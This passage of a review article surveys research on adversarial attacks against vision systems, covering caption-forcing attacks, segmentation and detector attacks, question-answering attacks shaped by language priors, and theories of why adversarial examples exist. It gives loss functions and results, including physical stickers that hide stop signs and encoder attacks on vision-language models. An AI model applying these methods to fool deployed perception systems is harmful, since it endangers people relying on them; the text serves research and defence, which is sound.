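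The objection is correct, but it barely affects the attack itself. Show-and-Fool's margin loss subtracts one logit from another, which cancels the neglected part, and its log-probability loss includes that part. The 52 per cent figure comes from maximising the logits alone, whereas Chen and colleagues based their reported results on the other two losses. The margin loss reached 66 per cent in the rerun.

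The other objection is that the margin loss scores each word separately, assuming that the earlier words match the target. It never compares the target with a complete rival sentence, whereas a captioner with beam search does. This is a weakness, but the original experiment had it too, so it cannot explain why the success rate fell.

Xu and colleagues state that their settings differed from Chen and colleagues'. They fixed the trade-off between the loss and the size of the change at 1 for every picture. For the margin loss, they used 10,000 as the constant that limits each word's lead, where Chen and colleagues' paper uses 1. They give 10,000 as the default in the published code. They measured distortion on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, which halves the norm, and used five targets per picture instead of one.

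Xu and colleagues do not say which of these lowered the success rate, and they warn that the comparison doesn't settle which method is better. The number of tries and the choice of trade-off probably mattered most. Chen and colleagues gave a failed attack more chances, with c as high as 10,000, while a fixed trade-off gives it only one. The trade-off also made a large difference in Xu and colleagues' own results for GEM, which succeeded against Show, Attend and Tell 94 per cent of the time at λ = 1 but only 41 per cent at λ = 10.

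The limit of 10,000 effectively removes the cap on each term, so the optimiser can keep raising the scores of target words that already rank first while other target words still do not. The distortion is consistent with this guess. The rerun's average of 1.74 equals 3.48 on Chen and colleagues' scale, well above their 2.213, so the attack made larger changes and still failed more often.

GEM did best in the rerun, with 71 per cent, compared with 44 per cent on the other copy of Show and Tell. So two systems with the same design can differ a good deal in how easily an attacker steers them, although the trade-off and the software had also changed.

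### Do the sentences carry over to other captioners?

Chen and colleagues took the pictures that had fooled Show and Tell and gave them to a second captioner, Show, Attend and Tell. They compared the sentences with scores such as BLEU instead of requiring an exact match, because two captioners often describe the same ordinary photograph in different words. They also raised ε, so that each target word had to win by a wider margin, and used larger values of c.

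| Setting | Average L2 | Levels per value | BLEU with the original caption | BLEU with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1, c = 10 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.203 | 0.109 |
| ε = 1, c = 1,000 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.077 | 0.198 |
| ε = 5, c = 1,000 | 11.0 | 2.7 | 0.068 | 0.240 |
| ε = 10, c = 1,000 | 21.8 | 5.4 | 0.066 | 0.245 |

The two systems' captions for unaltered photographs had a BLEU score of 0.352 against each other, which is a rough ceiling for transfer. The best setting came within about 0.11 of that score, but it used perturbations ten times as large as those that were enough for Show and Tell itself. Setting ε = 5 did almost as well with half the distortion.

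In one successful transfer, the target caption for a photograph of a bathroom was "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", and Show, Attend and Tell produced "A man on a surfboard in the air", keeping the meaning but not the exact wording. Chen and colleagues call these examples "highly transferable", a description that fits the best cases better than the averages. Both captioners used Inception v3, which should have made transfer easier.

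They also report success against a third captioner, NeuralTalk2, but the evidence is unclear. With an average L2 norm of 38, the BLEU score was 0.44 "between the original and transferred adversarial captions". Read literally, this means the new captions were still close to the originals, which would count against transfer.

Xu and colleagues tested transfer by the stricter standard of an identical sentence. They took pictures that forced a sentence on one of their three captioners and showed them to the other two, which produced the same sentence in at most 2.3 per cent of cases. Between 18 and 30 per cent of the words were in the right place, but much of that overlap is chance, because most captions begin with "a". On Show, Attend and Tell, even perturbations far too weak to force a sentence put 21 per cent of the words in the right place.

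Wu, Liu and colleagues later judged in *Learning Transferable Perturbations for Image Captioning* that adversarial examples from existing captioning attacks do not transfer well. Much as with targeted labels on classifiers, an attacker without access to the captioner could sometimes move the description towards a chosen subject by making a larger change to the image, but could hardly dictate the wording.

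### Sentences that the attacks could not force

Xu and colleagues also used their attack to test what kinds of sentence a captioner can produce. Nearly all the captions in their earlier tests were in the active voice, like most of the training captions. They then tried a few passive sentences, such as "A frisbee is played by a young boy on the beach." Show, Attend and Tell produced this sentence exactly. Show and Tell produced a caption about a man playing frisbee with a dog, and the third system produced "A frisbee is playing with a frisbee on the beach."

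None of the three could produce a relative clause. For the target "A young boy is playing with a frisbee which is orange on the beach", all three left out "which is orange". The test covered only a handful of sentences, so it cannot show how often such attacks fail, but it does support Chen and colleagues' decision to take their targets from the system's own captions.

Other failures show how strongly common phrases influence the decoder. When the target was "A ___ of people playing ___ game of soccer", Show, Attend and Tell put "soccer" in the second gap, because "playing soccer" is a common phrase, and then could not continue with "game of soccer". It wrote "A small of people playing soccer in a field." In another case, the system completed the target sentence about a baby on a bed with a laptop, then added "and a cord".

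A perturbation changes only the image. The decoder keeps the weights and phrasing patterns it learned in training, so an attacker can change a caption's subject much more easily than its grammar.

Untargeted attacks produced the oddest captions. In these attacks, Xu and colleagues lowered the probability of the original caption without choosing a replacement. For a photograph of a man playing tennis, Show, Attend and Tell generated "A girl" followed by a long run of the word "green". For one of a surfer, it generated "A woman is holding a dog is playing a blue bird in the water."

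When an untargeted attack pushes a picture out of one class, a classifier still outputs a valid label. Most of a captioner's possible outputs are nonsense, and the attack does nothing to steer it towards a proper sentence. Xu and colleagues therefore saw no point in counting how many captions an untargeted attack changes. They also concluded that captioning systems had not learned grammar very well. Two examples are weak evidence for that, but they show that the decoder's fluency depended on receiving image features like those it was trained on.

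## Do attention, localisation or knowledge of language protect a system?

An attacker cannot make a captioning system produce some sentences, because they don't fit the system's usual phrasing. In 2017 several researchers hoped that extra structure would protect vision systems more generally. A detector, for example, first finds the regions that contain objects. An attention mechanism gives more weight to the parts of a picture that matter for the task, and a question-answering system receives a question with the picture.

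Lu and colleagues, who had found that detectors still recognised altered road signs, argued that a detector places its boxes inexactly. An adversarial pattern would therefore reach the classifying part of the network shifted or rescaled, which might disrupt it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Can you fool AI with adversarial examples on a visual Turing test?*, suggested that a model might use what it had learned about language to resist attacks. (This is not the Xu whose group fixed single words in captions.)

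### Thousands of answers at once

Segmentation systems give every pixel a class, such as "road" or "person". Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, expected them to be harder to attack than classifiers, because the labels of neighbouring pixels depend on largely the same part of the picture, so an attacker cannot choose a separate change for each label.

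Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, treated every pixel, or every region that a detector proposes, as a small classification of its own. For each target n, they chose a random wrong class and minimised

loss = Σₙ (score of the correct class for n − score of the wrong class for n)

At every step, the sum includes only the targets that the network still gets right, so the attack does no further work on those it has already changed.

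Detectors posed the problem Lu's group had pointed to. Once the picture changed, the detector proposed new regions and sometimes classified them correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore loosened the filter that removes overlapping proposals, which raised the number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per picture. Any box the detector was likely to choose then lay within a few pixels of one the attack had targeted.

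| System | Accuracy before | After the attack | Same changes, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, AlexNet | 48.0% | 4.0% | 48.0% |
| Segmentation, VGG | 65.5% | 4.1% | 65.5% |
| Detection, ZFNet | 58.7% | 3.6% | 58.3% |
| Detection, VGG | 69.1% | 5.9% | 68.7% |

The root-mean-square change was less than one level out of 255. Shuffling the rows and columns of the perturbation made it harmless, so the damage came from its pattern and not its size. The effect of the perturbations also depended on the network's design. Those made for one ZFNet detector cut the accuracy of another ZFNet detector, trained on more pictures, from 61 to 22 per cent, but they cut the VGG detector's accuracy only from 69 to 66 per cent.

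Metzen and colleagues went further, computing a single pattern that made a segmentation network produce the map of one particular street for any street scene. The pattern changed pixel values by at most ten levels. On new pictures, 91 per cent of the pixels received the label from the chosen map. Some of that agreement is probably chance, since most street scenes have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides.

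A second pattern was meant to hide pedestrians and leave the rest of the map unchanged. It relabelled 92 per cent of the pixels that the network had marked as people and preserved 86 per cent of the others. Metzen and colleagues had to give the pedestrian pixels nearly all the weight in the loss because there were so few of them. With equal weights, the pattern hid only 41 per cent of them. On a network of a different design, the street pattern ruined the segmentation but did not produce the chosen map.

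Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, dealt with tasks whose official score has no useful gradient. A system that locates a person's joints, for instance, earns credit for each joint it places close enough to the right spot, so a slight movement usually leaves the score unchanged. Their loss multiplies the task's own error measure by a smooth factor that depends on how far the model's score for one answer leads its score for another:

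loss = P(score of y − score of ŷ < γ) × error(ŷ, y)

Here ŷ is the model's answer, y is the correct or desired one, and γ is a random number from a normal distribution. The first factor has a gradient, and the second measures what the attacker cares about. With this loss, the attack reduced the share of correctly placed joints to zero within about 100 steps. With the ordinary training loss, it had not done so after 300. Cisse and colleagues also made the system report that a standing person was lying down, and made a segmentation network produce the outline of a cartoon minion from a street scene.

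Having to locate objects made detectors harder to fool with physical attacks, but not immune to them. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes posters and stickers that made a detector miss a real stop sign, and other stickers that made it report signs that weren't there. Earlier stickers, made for classifiers, had not been strong enough to fool a detector. *ShapeShifter* (2018) also fooled a detector, with patterns that a person would probably notice.

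### The same sentence for every region

DenseCap, a dense captioning system, finds many regions in a picture and writes a short caption for each. In a revised version of their paper, Xu and colleagues attacked it by keeping the regions fixed and assigning the same target sentence to all of them. This turned the task into many captioning attacks on one picture, and they optimised a single perturbation to make the target likely in every region at once.

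For all but 17 of 5,000 pairs of image and target caption, at least one of DenseCap's top five captions matched the target. A match did not have to be identical to the target, and exact matches were less common. The result is therefore good evidence that an attacker can choose what DenseCap describes, but weaker evidence that the attacker can choose every word.

### Changing the answer to a question

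In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues tested two systems that answer questions about pictures. Both choose from about 3,000 frequent answers, so they are classifiers that take a question as well as a picture.

MCB, which won a 2016 competition, turns the picture and the question into lists of numbers and combines them to compute an attention map, a set of weights that add up to 1 over the parts of the picture. For "What color is the traffic light?", the area around the light should get most of the weight. MCB then uses these weights to average the image features and picks an answer. N2NMN instead assembles a network for each question from nine kinds of module, such as one that finds an object and one that compares two things.

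The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, and minimises

−log p(target) + [log 3,000 + log p(current answer)] + 10 × max(0, d − 18)

The part in square brackets applies only while the system's current answer differs from the target. The two log-probabilities then together equal the gap between two logits, as in Carlini and Wagner's loss. Once the system's answer matches the target, the first term continues to raise the target's probability. The last term keeps d, the root-mean-square change in levels, below 20.

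That limit is generous, nearly forty times the average change that Show-and-Fool needed, and the attack isn't designed to stay far below it. But the limit probably wasn't the main reason the attack succeeded, because a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that penalised all changes came within two percentage points of it in the tests on frequent and rare answers.

Xu and colleagues first picked 100 pictures at random. For each, they chose by hand a question that both systems answered correctly and a plausible wrong answer as the target, such as "red" for a green traffic light. They then tried 3,000 frequent and 3,000 rare question-answer pairs on each of five photographs.

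| Answer demanded | MCB | N2NMN |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible but wrong, chosen by hand | 100% | 100% |
| Frequent pairs | 98.1–98.2% | 98.4–98.5% |
| Rare pairs | 91.2–92.1% | 90.0–93.8% |

For the frequent and rare pairs together, the success rate was between 94 and 96 per cent on every photograph. Xu and colleagues did not make sure that each of these answers was wrong for the photograph, and they used the two larger sets mainly to study failures. The smaller set of 100 is better evidence of harm, and nearly all of its false answers had a probability above 0.7.

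The attention maps changed too. In one picture, both systems had given most weight to a stop sign when asked about the traffic sign. After the attack, the weight moved to a street-name sign, and the answer became "one way". The attack was designed only to change the answer, and shifting the attention was one way to do that.

Attention weights come from a softmax, so an attacker can change them as easily as class probabilities. If two regions have scores of 3 and 1, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the attacker lowers the first score to 1.5 and raises the second to 2.5, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73.

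Xu and colleagues show only three such pictures, but later work found similar shifts. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows examples in which attention to the most prominent regions falls as an attack proceeds. Attackers can also use the maps directly. The survey *From text to multimodal* (2023) describes "Attend and Attack", which feeds a system's attention maps to a second network that produces the perturbation. Attention had not protected captioners either, since the attack that fixed single words succeeded more often on the system with attention.

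However, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) found in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* that attention made an adversarially trained classifier considerably more robust. The model processed the image in several steps, and adding steps made it harder to attack. Some successful attacks contained shapes from the target class that a person could recognise, and these drew the model's attention away from the main object. Unlike this model, MCB and N2NMN were not trained against attacks.

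### Answers that do not fit the question

Xu and colleagues also tried to make the systems give answers that made no sense, such as a colour in reply to a "How many" question. With 100 such question-and-answer pairs and five photographs, the success rate fell to 7.8 per cent for MCB and 4.6 per cent for N2NMN.

Whether an attack succeeded depended little on the photograph. In the earlier tests, most pairs of question and answer worked either on all five photographs or on none. For MCB, 89 per cent of the rare pairs worked on all five and 6 per cent on none. In a larger test with 5,000 photographs, five common pairs succeeded every time. But MCB did not answer "playing wii" for any photograph when asked why a girl was standing in the middle of a room with an object in each hand, and usually answered "yes". N2NMN gave "japan" as the maker of a plane for only one photograph, and mostly answered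 "china" for the rest.

Xu and colleagues call this the language prior. The question alone makes some answers likely and others very unlikely, whatever the picture shows. A simplified example shows why changing the photograph would not help. Suppose each answer's logit is the sum of a part from the picture and a part from the question, and an attack can shift the gap between two answers' logits by at most 15. If "green" leads "red" by 5 and "seven" by 23, the attacker can change the answer to "red" but not to "seven". With another photograph the gaps might be 7 and 21, and the outcome would be the same.

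Researchers already knew that such priors were a fault. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) found that in the standard dataset "tennis" was the right answer to 41 per cent of questions beginning "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87 per cent. A model that never received the picture scored 48 per cent overall, compared with 60 per cent for MCB. When Goyal and colleagues tested MCB on a new set, in which most questions came with two similar pictures with different answers, its score dropped to 54 per cent. *Visual Question Answering* (2016) reports that a group of MCB models identified sports far better when asked "What sport are they playing?" than when asked "What are they doing?"

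### Protection or a limit on the answers?

The low success rates could mean that knowledge of language defends a system against altered pictures, or that the system hardly ever gives certain answers to certain questions, with or without an attacker.

A test by Xu and colleagues favours the second reading. They asked both systems "What sport is this?" about 5,000 ordinary photographs and counted the answers. Then they took one photograph and tried to force each answer in turn. The attack could force every answer that a system had given at least once, and the more frequent answers tended to reach higher probabilities. The test used only one question and one starting photograph, but its result agrees with the assumption behind Show-and-Fool, which took its target sentences from the captioner's own output.

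A defence should also preserve the correct answer, and a failed targeted attack does not show that it did. Xu and colleagues tried to make MCB answer "navy" when asked why a man was wearing a head covering, and on one photograph its answer changed from the correct "protection" to "yes". Other attacks failed only on wording, as when both systems answered "left" instead of the target "to left".

The same limit can also cause errors when there is no attacker. If N2NMN almost never names Japan as the maker of a plane, it will probably get a real Japanese plane wrong too. The prior stops an attacker who needs a very unusual answer, but most of the wrong answers that could do harm are common ones. For example, "red" and "green" are both common answers to a question about a traffic light, and the attack always worked in that case.

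Xu and colleagues conclude that N2NMN's modular design makes it slightly more resilient than MCB. The evidence is thin, since N2NMN was easier to attack with the frequent pairs and on three of the five photographs with the rare pairs. However, its forced answers had lower probabilities, and it gave fewer irrelevant answers to the sports question. Xu and colleagues take the fewer irrelevant answers as a sign of a stronger language prior, so the advantage may again be a narrower range of answers. The modules themselves do little to hinder an attacker. N2NMN arranges them according to the question, so for a known question the network is fixed and the attacker can compute its gradients as usual.

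Reading a question may also help protect a system, because the attacker has to guess what the user will ask. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested newer models that answer in free text. After an attack on the main object in a picture, one of them, LLaVA, described the picture completely wrongly but still answered most questions about other things in it correctly.

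### Access to the whole system

Xu and colleagues assumed white-box access and no defence, and the main attacks on segmentation, detection and poses also used the target network's gradients. The results show that regions, attention and modules did not stop an attacker who could compute gradients through them, but provide much less evidence about attackers who cannot.

The tests without such access gave mixed results. Of the 100 pictures altered to force a chosen answer from MCB, 79 also worked on N2NMN, and 60 of those made for N2NMN worked on MCB. These rates are far higher than Liu's group had found for chosen labels on classifiers attacked one at a time. Xu and colleagues attribute the high rates to the pretrained image encoder that both systems used, ResNet-152. The weak transfer between detectors of different designs fits this explanation.

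A shared encoder is a realistic weakness because developers often build on one that anyone can download. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) attacks only the encoder of a current model, without computing gradients through the language part, and gets the model to describe a military tank as an ambulance. *VQAttack* (2024) uses publicly available pretrained models to attack question-answering systems derived from them, though it counts any wrong answer as a success.

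## Is the fault in the models or in the data?

The linear argument explains how small changes can add up to a large one, but not why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit so easily, or why separately trained networks end up with the same weaknesses. Since 2016 researchers have proposed other causes, some in the models and some in the data. Better training could fix a fault in the models. But if fragile patterns in the training images really do predict the labels, even a model that learns the data perfectly will be easy to fool.

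### A boundary that runs close to the images

Tanay and Griffin, who had criticised the linear argument, blamed adversarial examples on tilted decision boundaries. Real images fill only a thin slice of the space of possible pixel values. Training makes the boundary separate the classes within that slice but does little to constrain it outside, where it may pass very close to the images.

Suppose an image has two values, x₁, which is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and x₂, which is always 0. A classifier with the score x₁ separates the classes perfectly, and an attacker has to move an image by 1 to reach its boundary. A classifier with the score x₁ + 10x₂ is equally accurate, because it gives every real image the same score. But its boundary is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from each image, and an attacker can reach it by changing almost only x₂.

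Real images vary a little in every direction, but tilting the classification boundary can still leave almost all their labels unchanged. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the images have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2 per cent of the images. When there are thousands of other directions, random noise seldom points in the one an attacker could exploit, which fits the finding that networks withstand noise.

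Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt against a simple classifier that picks the class with the nearest average image. In the two-value example, that classifier has the score x₁, and the other is tilted 84 degrees from it. Some tilt improves accuracy, because a direction in which images vary little can still help tell the classes apart. Further tilt makes the classifier easier to fool without making it more accurate. In experiments with linear support vector machines, a weak penalty on large weights let the classifier overfit and tilt too far, while a very strong penalty produced the nearest-average classifier.

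The mathematics covers only linear classifiers, and Tanay and Griffin argue that these have a weaker kind of adversarial example than deep networks do. A stronger penalty also reduces accuracy, as Szegedy's group had found with its linear digit classifiers.

### Rare errors that lie close to everything

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used synthetic points instead of photographs. Each point lay on one of two spheres in 500-dimensional space, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task was to classify which sphere it was on. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones.

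They then ran a gradient attack that moved a point only along its own sphere, so the correct answer could not change. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The explanation lies in the shape of high-dimensional spheres. In n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 is typically about 1/√n in size, so nearly all points lie close to the equator, whichever direction counts as north. Suppose a classifier gets 1 per cent of the sphere wrong, and all its errors form a cap around the north pole. With n = 500, the cap has to reach down to 2.33/√500, or about 0.10, above the equator to cover that much surface. No other arrangement keeps the errors further from the remaining points on average. Gilmer and colleagues therefore derived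 this limit, which holds for any classifier:

average distance to the nearest error ≲ Φ⁻¹(accuracy)/√n

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. An accuracy of 99 per cent gives a distance of about 0.10. Cutting the errors to one in a million raises the distance only to 0.21.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and all came close to this limit. For this task, explaining why networks have adversarial examples therefore means explaining why they make any errors at all. One of the designs could represent the perfect solution, which required 500 coefficients to lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 coefficients were outside that range. Those that were too high and those that were too low cancelled out for almost every point, so the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. When the same network received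 new points throughout training, it learned the perfect solution and had no adversarial examples.

The argument is much weaker for photographs, which do not lie evenly on a sphere. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that covered 1 per cent of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified fewer digits, 0.7 per cent, but the average distance to its errors was only 1.3. Given the shape of the data, the errors could have been five times as far away, so there must be another reason they were so close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

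### When is every classifier vulnerable?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replaced the sphere with the space that images actually occupy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every image is a point in a cube with n dimensions. Take any classifier that gives every point in the cube a label, and any class that receives at most half of the cube. For a random image of that class, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong, or gives another label to some point within an L2 distance of ε, is at least

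1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U, the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube, measures how tightly its images cluster and equals 1 if they are spread evenly. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.97 per cent. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, ε = 1 is a root-mean-square change of less than one level.

But a class with U = 1 would consist of random static. Real images cluster far more, which can make U enormous. If the images of a CIFAR-10 class were spread evenly over a smaller cube, half as wide in each of the 3,072 dimensions, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18. That is a root-mean-square change of some 85 levels, which anyone would notice.

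Tanay and Griffin had objected that extra pixels alone do not help an attacker, and Shafahi and colleagues proved this for the best possible classifier. If an MNIST digit is enlarged by turning each pixel into a two-by-two block of identical pixels, the norm of the image doubles, and so does the size of the perturbation needed to fool that classifier. Ordinary classifiers did become easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but adversarially trained ones followed the prediction closely, so the extra weakness came from how the ordinary classifiers were trained.

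The variety of the images mattered much more than their size. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values and digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136, yet the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute at least part of this difference to the data, because varied photographs cluster less than digits and so have a smaller U.

Nobody knows the value of U for natural photographs, and Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the size of the change. But the theorem covers any rule that labels every image, including a person's judgement. If people still name photographs correctly after small changes, then photographs are too tightly clustered for the theorem to rule out robustness at those sizes, and a robust classifier is possible in principle.

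### Networks that have learned nothing

The February 2026 theorem in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* is about the networks rather than the images. It covers convolutional networks with random weights that sort inputs into two classes by the sign of the output. It limits their depth and width and assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes the common ReLU units. For any given input with bounded values, one short gradient step then has at least a 95 per cent chance of changing the label.

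The core of the proof rests on three facts about such networks, each of which is very likely:

- The output is small, between −a and a.
- The input gradient has a norm of at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its norm stays above 2C/3.

Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore moves the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. That is more than a, so the output changes sign and the label flips. With a = 1 and C = 3, for example, moving the input by 0.67 changes the output by at least 1.33.

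This proof involves no training data, so a network can be vulnerable before it has learned anything. According to *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), other researchers have proved that adversarial examples also exist in trained networks, but only in those with two layers.

### Learning from the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image datasets contain many features that are useful but not robust. They define a feature as any function that computes a number from an image. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives an attack. Training rewards accuracy, so networks learn non-robust features that people cannot make sense of, along with familiar ones such as ears and tails.

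A fragile feature can be the best one available. Suppose feature A averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while feature B averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A alone identifies the class in 84 per cent of cases, while B is almost never wrong. The best linear classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for A and 1,000 for B. A typical image of the first class then scores 1 + 100 = 101. An attacker can change the label by lowering B by slightly more than 0.1, but would have to lower A by more than 101 to get the same result.

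To test whether networks really use such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on a set of images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, and make a small perturbation so that the classifier gives the image that label.
3. Relabel the altered image with the target class. A picture that still looks like a dog may now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on nothing but these altered images and their new labels.
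5. Test it on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10 the perturbations had an L2 norm of 0.5, or about 2.3 levels per value. In one version of the experiment, the target class was random. In another, it depended on the original class, so all dogs, for instance, received the same wrong label. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy on the ordinary test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
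|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the fixed version, if the new classifier had learned from what people see in the pictures, it would have called real dogs "cats" and scored close to zero. Instead it was right 43.7 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 10 per cent. Only the perturbations linked the training images to the correct meaning of their labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class and help to identify it.

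This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer. Separately trained networks learn the same fragile patterns because the patterns are in the data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that had learned most from these images.

In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the fragile features from the data. For each training image, they searched for a new image that produced nearly the same values in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Each search started from a randomly chosen picture, so whatever remained of it carried no information about the label. A classifier trained on the new images in the ordinary way was accurate on the normal test set and resisted attacks considerably better than usual. When the search used an ordinary network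 instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance to attacks.

The same kind of network, trained the same way, can thus be robust or fragile depending on the images. But the images that produced the robust classifier were made using a network that had already gone through adversarial training, so this doesn't show that anyone could clean a dataset without such a network.

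### Features or bugs?

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims and published their replies in August 2019. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of its contributors, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the wrong-label experiment.

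Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked whether the new classifier had learned from faint traces of ordinary, robust features. An attack that pushes a picture towards "cat" could make it slightly more catlike in ways that people would recognise if the change were larger. With random target labels, such a trace would be the only visible clue to the label. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten robust features alone. With random labels it reached 23.5 per cent on the CIFAR-10 test set, and with fixed target labels it reached 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The fixed version is therefore the better evidence, although its accuracy is lower. Goh compares the 23.5 per cent with a total of 88 per cent, but that matches the figure for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3 per cent, so leakage may account for a larger part of it than Goh's comparison suggests.

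Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no useful patterns. The attack pushed an image towards the target class for one network while ensuring that ten other networks trained on the same data still labelled it correctly. The images fooled the chosen network about 99 per cent of the time but hardly ever fooled a newly trained one.

Nakkiran then repeated the wrong-label experiment, using the next class on the list as the target for every image. The table compares ordinary attacks with the new ones. Its last column shows how often the classifier named the next class on the list, as it would if it had learned from the visible content.

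| Attack used on the training images | Transfer to a new network | New classifier gives the correct label | New classifier gives the next label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The classifier learned nothing about real images from the new perturbations, so it learned from the visible content instead. Some adversarial examples are therefore accidents of a single network, or "bugs" in this debate's terms.

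Nakkiran also showed that such bugs can arise even when the data has no fragile features. The task was to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and the wrong label on 10 per cent of the training examples. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and a sensible classifier would withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A ResNet-18 was robust after a single pass through the training data. Once it had trained long enough to fit the wrong labels too, changes of 0.01 were enough to alter its answer for nearly every test picture.

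In a third reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the perturbations were necessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, had it label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images and their wrong labels scored 49.7 per cent on the test set. In another experiment, a network that could read digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothes. A second network, trained only on those pictures and labels, then read real digits with 91 per cent accuracy. Wallace concludes that a network's errors carry information about what it has learned, some of which another network can recover from them.

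In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept the results but not the conclusion. They point out that a new network can learn something useful from another network's errors only if useful features caused those errors. Nakkiran's images support this reply, because their labels also came from a trained network's errors, yet a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. The group adds that it never meant to claim that bugs do not exist or that the dataset is the only cause.

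### More features than dimensions

In 2025, researchers looked for the cause in how networks store what they learn. Each layer represents an image as a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space, and a feature can be a direction in that space rather than a single number. Only n directions can all be at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most images, a network can store many more than n features by using directions that are almost at right angles. Researchers call this superposition.

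When features overlap, one that is present in an image also slightly activates others that are not. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes how networks limit this interference with thresholds that suppress weak signals, which work well as long as the interference is random. Suppose 20 features each overlap with the feature "cat" by 0.1, and each has an activation of 0.5 or −0.5. Each then adds 0.05 to the "cat" signal or subtracts 0.05 from it. With random signs, the total is typically about 0.2, which a suitable threshold removes. An attacker who gives all 20 the right sign produces a signal of 1. This is the linear argument again, with overlapping features in place of pixels, and the effect can grow from layer to layer.

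In 2022, experiments with toy models, small networks that researchers build to study one mechanism, demonstrated attacks that exploit superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extended the tests to vision transformers. It found that the way features occur in the data, especially how rare they are and which ones occur together, determines how the network arranges them, and that this arrangement can be used to predict which attacks will work. The experiments show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not whether a network without it would be safe or how much of the weakness of large networks it causes.

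The wrong-label experiment is a problem for the simplest version of this account. If a perturbation consisted only of unrelated features that happen to overlap with "cat", a network trained on such images should do badly on real cats, as a network trained on Nakkiran's images did. The account could still fit the result if the features that overlap with "cat" also tend to occur in photographs of cats.

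### Do the changes mean anything to people?

Ilyas and colleagues call the fragile features "incomprehensible to humans". If that were strictly true, adversarial perturbations should not affect what people see.

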